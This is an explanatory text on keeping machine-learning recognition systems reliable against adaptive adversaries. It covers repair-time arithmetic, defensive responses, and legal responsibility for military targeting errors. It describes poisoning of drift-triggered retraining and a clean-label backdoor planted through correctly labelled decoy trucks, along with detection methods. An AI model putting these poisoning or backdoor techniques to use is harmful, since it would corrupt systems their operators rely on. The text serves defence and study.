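An operator can turn these stages into a share of time:

share of time weak = (days to notice + days to repair) / days between the adversary's changes

If the adversary changes its signature every 30 days, and the operator takes 5 days to notice and 10 to repair, the system is weak half the time. Noticing in 2 days cuts this to 40%, and halving the repair time instead cuts it to 33%. If the adversary changed every 15 days, the system would always be weak under the original schedule. The roadside operator, which misses 48 extra targets a day while its system is weak, misses 720 in each 30-day cycle, or 576 with the faster detection.

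Few organisations publish their repair times, but one exception is Project AMMO, a US Navy programme that keeps the recognition models in mine-hunting underwater drones up to date. According to *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs*, from the programme's main software contractor, Domino Data Lab, the programme cut retraining from 12 months to 6 days and deployment to the drones from 6 months to 6 days. A press release from the company instead gives two weeks for each step. Reuters (2026) reports that the Navy has since awarded the company a contract worth up to $99.7 million for software that could train the drones to recognise new types of mine within days.

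These are a contractor's figures, and they don't include the time needed to notice a new mine. Suppose the Navy faced the adversary in the calculation above, noticed each change in 5 days, then retrained its system and deployed the update. If retraining and deployment took 6 days each, the system would be weak 57% of the time. If they took two weeks each, the adversary would change again before the repair arrived. The old 18-month cycle would have been far too slow, though real mines probably change much more slowly than paint.

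### Responses from fastest to slowest

| Response | Time to take effect | Main cost | What the adversary can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| People review suspicious trucks | Hours | Reviewers' time | Police have started stopping repainted trucks |
| Lower threshold | Hours | More harmless vehicles flagged | Police are stopping more vehicles of every kind |
| Second sensor | Hours if already running, otherwise months | Equipment and extra false alarms | Paint alone no longer works |
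| Spare or earlier model | Hours if the operator has kept one | Often lower accuracy | Some old disguises may work again |
| Retraining | Days to weeks | Labels, tests and the risk of poisoned data | This paint no longer works, but another might |
| New rules of use | Weeks | Staff training | Possibly everything, if the rules become public |

The roadside operator can send reviewers every unflagged truck whose colour differs from its registration record. Suppose this selects the 56 repainted trucks that the camera misses each day and 60 harmless ones whose owners never reported a new colour. At ten seconds a photograph, reviewing them takes about 20 minutes a day. But someone has to check each photograph as the truck passes, because the police are only a few kilometres down the road. If reviewers are on duty for half the day, they catch about 28 of the 56.

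This partial measure still helps a great deal because it works during the repair. The operator would lose 48 extra targets a day for the 5 days before anyone notices and 20 a day for the 10 days of repair, 440 in all. The measure would save more targets than noticing the attack three days earlier. An adversary could try to overwhelm the reviewers with decoys, but Zhang and colleagues point out that decoys also give the defender examples to train on immediately.

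Suppose the operator lowers the threshold, which takes one setting, far enough to flag another 500 vehicles a day. This catches none of the repainted trucks that the camera misses, because they score far below the threshold, among thousands of cars. The additional flags consist of about nine of the 12 missed trucks in their old colours and about 491 false alarms.

If the paint had instead pushed the 56 trucks only just below the threshold, the same change might also catch 42 of them, with about nine false alarms for each extra target. Either way, reviewers would face 730 flags a day instead of 230. The operator should therefore look up the stored scores of the missed trucks before changing the threshold.

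If the operator already has the radar described earlier, the system can flag any vehicle that either the radar or the original sensor recognises. After the repainting, this finds 166 of the 200 targets instead of 132. Requiring both sensors to agree would reduce false alarms but find only 66 targets, and an adversary would have to fool just one sensor to avoid being flagged.

A majority vote among three sensors can fail too. Zhang and colleagues examine the March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle across the road. Two of the car's three sensor systems failed to recognise her correctly. The software also changed its classification of her at least six times in 5.6 seconds and discarded the record of her movement each time, so it never detected that she was crossing the car's path. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a system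 track each object over time, even when its label changes. A roadside system could similarly carry over data about a truck from earlier cameras or days.

Operators should be able to restore an earlier model, but that rarely helps against a newly painted disguise. A spare model is more useful after an adversary steals the deployed model and can test disguises on its own copy. Zhang and colleagues tested preparing for this by splitting the training data, training a separate model on each part and keeping all but one in reserve.

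Splitting the data lowered accuracy considerably. Under attack from someone without access to the model, a single model trained on all the data was right 18% of the time, while three models, each trained on a third of the data, were right only 10–12% of the time. A thief who had the full model could push its accuracy down to 8%, so replacing it with one of the spares would have raised accuracy by a few points at most. The networks and images in this test were small, and an operator with more data might lose less accuracy by splitting it.

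Retraining a model on a known disguise can work very well. Zhang and colleagues added simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal objects that appear very bright on radar, to military vehicles in radar images. The detector's mean average precision fell from 57% to 32%, and retraining on images with reflectors brought it back to 56%. They conclude that an adversary can use such an attack only once if the defender discovers it. Experts interviewed in Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* likewise expect any vivid pattern, such as the stripes on Russian trucks, to work only briefly.

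But the retrained detector had only learned to handle the reflector in its training data. Sometimes the operator can remove the feature that the adversary is changing. Zhang and colleagues suggest converting every recording to the lowest sampling rate before analysis for the speaker recognition system that failed on recordings with a lower rate. Similarly, a roadside model could be trained on pictures without colour. Most repainting would then be useless to the adversary, but stripes would still show, and the model would lose any accuracy it had gained from colour.

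**Rules of use.** The operator can also change how people use the system, for example by sending police to make random checks every day or by requiring a second source before a stop. The operator can even switch the system off, but this may be what the adversary wants. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024), a legal analysis of countermeasures against military AI, describes adversaries who don't care which errors they cause, as long as the errors make the other side lose trust in the system and withdraw it. Switching off the roadside camera would help the smugglers more than the repainting did, because the camera still finds 132 targets a day.

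### Retraining on what the adversary supplies

Many systems retrain automatically. When a drift detector issues a warning that the data are starting to change, the system begins storing recent inputs. If the change continues, the system trains a new model on those inputs to replace the old one. An adversary who can set off the detector can therefore supply some of the training data.

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, tested how much damage poisoning can do. They used 12 data streams, half of them artificial, with one million to 9.6 million inputs each, and paired the same kind of classifier with each of five standard drift detectors. In one set of tests, they gave wrong labels to between 5% and 25% of the inputs, chosen at random. Accuracy stayed acceptable at 5% and 10% but kept falling at higher shares,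 in many cases almost to the level of random guessing.

In the other tests, they inserted between 10 and 100 groups of 250 artificial inputs. Each group formed a consistent pattern, so it looked like a real change rather than scattered errors. With all five detectors, accuracy fell below random guessing. Even 100 groups contain only 25,000 inputs, about 2.5% of the shortest streams, so a small amount of organised false data did more harm than a much larger amount of random error.

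Korycki and Krawczyk also built a detector that gives less weight to unusual inputs during its own training. Its accuracy did not drop sharply even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. But they generated the attacks themselves, and no adversary had the chance to study the new detector and adapt to it.

They describe two further uses of false data. An adversary can insert it during a real change, so that the system receives contradictory examples and adapts more slowly. The adversary can also use it to waste labellers' time, because false examples look new and therefore worth checking, even if the labellers recognise every one as false.

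The roadside adversary can't easily change labels, which come from police and reviewers, but it can submit examples that they will label correctly. The attacker in Yang and colleagues' malware tests did this with marked harmless programs. Suppose the adversary sends 40 honest trucks past the camera, each with a yellow panel on its side, and reviewers correctly label them harmless. After retraining, a yellow panel may help the adversary's target vehicles pass as harmless. Researchers call this a clean-label backdoor. Checking the labels cannot reveal it because they are all correct.

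Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, warn that drift detectors can mistake such examples for ordinary new data and pass them on for retraining. Detectors that watch the error rate may miss them because the model still classifies them correctly. Their own method adds random noise of increasing strength to an input and measures how much the model's raw score for "malicious" moves:

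change = |average score with noise − score without noise| / |score without noise| × 100

If the score is −4 without noise and averages −1 with it, the change is 75%. Noise that damages the hidden mark can change the model's decision, so scores were expected to change most for marked inputs, less for unfamiliar but honest ones, and least for familiar ones. Preliminary tests on network traffic and Android apps gave strong signals of this kind. The noise must be strong enough to damage the mark but not so strong that it disturbs every input.

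The method looks for marked inputs after a model has learned the mark, so an operator would have to run it on the retrained model before deployment. A large yellow panel would also survive pixel noise. The roadside operator could instead collect features that have recently become common among harmless trucks, paste each onto old photographs of known targets, and check whether the new model's scores fall. Limiting how many training examples come from one owner or one week also helps, as does trying the new model on the fixed test set.

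### What a visible response gives away

The 30-day calculation assumes that the adversary changes its signature on a schedule. A real adversary will probably change when its current disguise stops working. If it needs A days after the repair to find a new one, and the system was weak for W days before that, then:

share of time weak = W / (W + A)

With W and A both at 15 days, the system is weak half the time, as before. But if the adversary recognises the response at once and finds new paint in 3 days, the system is weak 83% of the time. If the operator noticed the attack three days sooner, that would fall only to 80%. Against an adversary this fast, slowing its search helps more than speeding up the repair.

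An immediate response makes it easy for the adversary to search for a disguise that works. When police stop few repainted trucks one week and nearly all of them the next, the adversary knows that the operator has detected the repainting. If the adversary has also been trying tarpaulins and false liveries, it can see which of these still work.

Some online game publishers automatically record which players use a cheating program but leave their accounts open, then close them weeks later in one large batch, often called a ban wave. By then the program's makers may have released several versions, and they can't easily tell which one led to their customers being detected. The drawback is that honest players keep losing to known cheats until the accounts are closed.

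The roadside operator could do the same by running the retrained model silently, recording which trucks it flags, and having police act on all of them two weeks later. The system would then be weak for 29 days instead of 15. For the share of weak time to improve, the adversary's search must grow by a larger factor than the weak period does:

new A / old A > (W + delay) / W

Here the right side is 29/15, so the delay is worthwhile if it lengthens the search from 3 days to more than about 6. Waiting is harder to justify for an operator who notices and repairs within 3 days, because the right side is then 17/3 and the same delay would have to lengthen the search to more than 17 days.

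The calculation leaves out the benefit of stopping 80 trucks at once, which may hurt the adversary more than losing them gradually. It also leaves out the harm done while the operator waits. Over two weeks another 672 targets get through, causing $336,000 of harm at the invented figure of $500 each used earlier. The operator could have reduced that harm, and the people affected may reasonably ask why nobody acted on what the operator knew.

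Operators can hide some of the information without waiting so long. Police could stop repainted trucks on a different road, or stop randomly chosen vehicles as well. This conceals the reason for any one stop, though the defence may ask for it if a case goes to court.

### Harmless vehicles and responsibility for harm

Lowering the threshold also flags people who have nothing to do with the attack. In the case where it worked, the roadside operator gained 51 targets a day but flagged another 449 harmless vehicles. Lowering it only for trucks would reduce these false alarms. If a fifth of the 500 extra flags were trucks, including all 51 targets, the operator would still gain those targets with only 49 more false alarms a day.

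Those 49 fall on just 800 harmless trucks. If about 20 of them already set off a false alarm each day, a harmless truck that passes 40 times a month would go from about one flag a month to three or four. Some would be flagged much more often than that, because a truck that happens to resemble the smugglers' trucks will look the same to the camera on every trip. Having a person review each flag can spare harmless drivers a police stop. The operator could also exempt trucks that police have already checked, but an adversary might then copy their number plates.

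When the recognition system guides a weapon, a false alarm can kill someone. Kwik asks who is legally responsible if a countermeasure leads such a weapon to strike the wrong target, for instance because an enemy has made it mistake handbags for rifles near a busy market. Under international humanitarian law, the law that governs armed conflict, the party that carries out an attack must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. Normally that party is the one using the weapon. Kwik argues that these duties can also fall on the author of the countermeasure, depending on what that author intended or could foresee:

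| Purpose of the countermeasure | Is its author carrying out an attack? |
|---|---|
| Make the weapon strike its own side | Yes |
| Make the weapon strike civilians | Yes, and possibly committing a war crime |
| Make the weapon fire at things that aren't there | If harm was reasonably foreseeable |
| Make the weapon less accurate in general | If harm was reasonably foreseeable |
| Hide the author's own forces | Generally no, though some would say yes if it seriously weakens the enemy's military capacity |

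Courts need not accept this framework. The Oslo Manual of 2020, also a non-binding statement by experts, covers similar cases in which a hacker foresees that a weapon will strike indiscriminately but doesn't intend it, and it leaves the attacker's duties with the weapon's user. Kwik goes further because even a careful user may be unable to see a faint pattern before the weapon reacts to it. If the user alone were responsible then, nobody able to prevent the harm would have a duty to do so.

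The user of a system remains responsible even when the enemy who created the countermeasure shares that responsibility. Kwik holds that the user must keep checking whether the system is still reliable and must intervene when it puts civilians in unexpected danger, even if the enemy has broken the law. This applies only to countermeasures that the user could foresee and identify. An operator whose monitors have detected a countermeasure would find it hard to argue that it was neither foreseeable nor identifiable.

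On this view, hiding trucks is usually not an attack, so if a military operator lowers the threshold to find hidden trucks and the weapon destroys a civilian truck, the operator would remain responsible. Delayed enforcement is also much harder to justify here than in a game, because an operator who knows that a countermeasure is steering the weapon towards civilians has a duty to step in, even if this reveals to the enemy what the operator has noticed.
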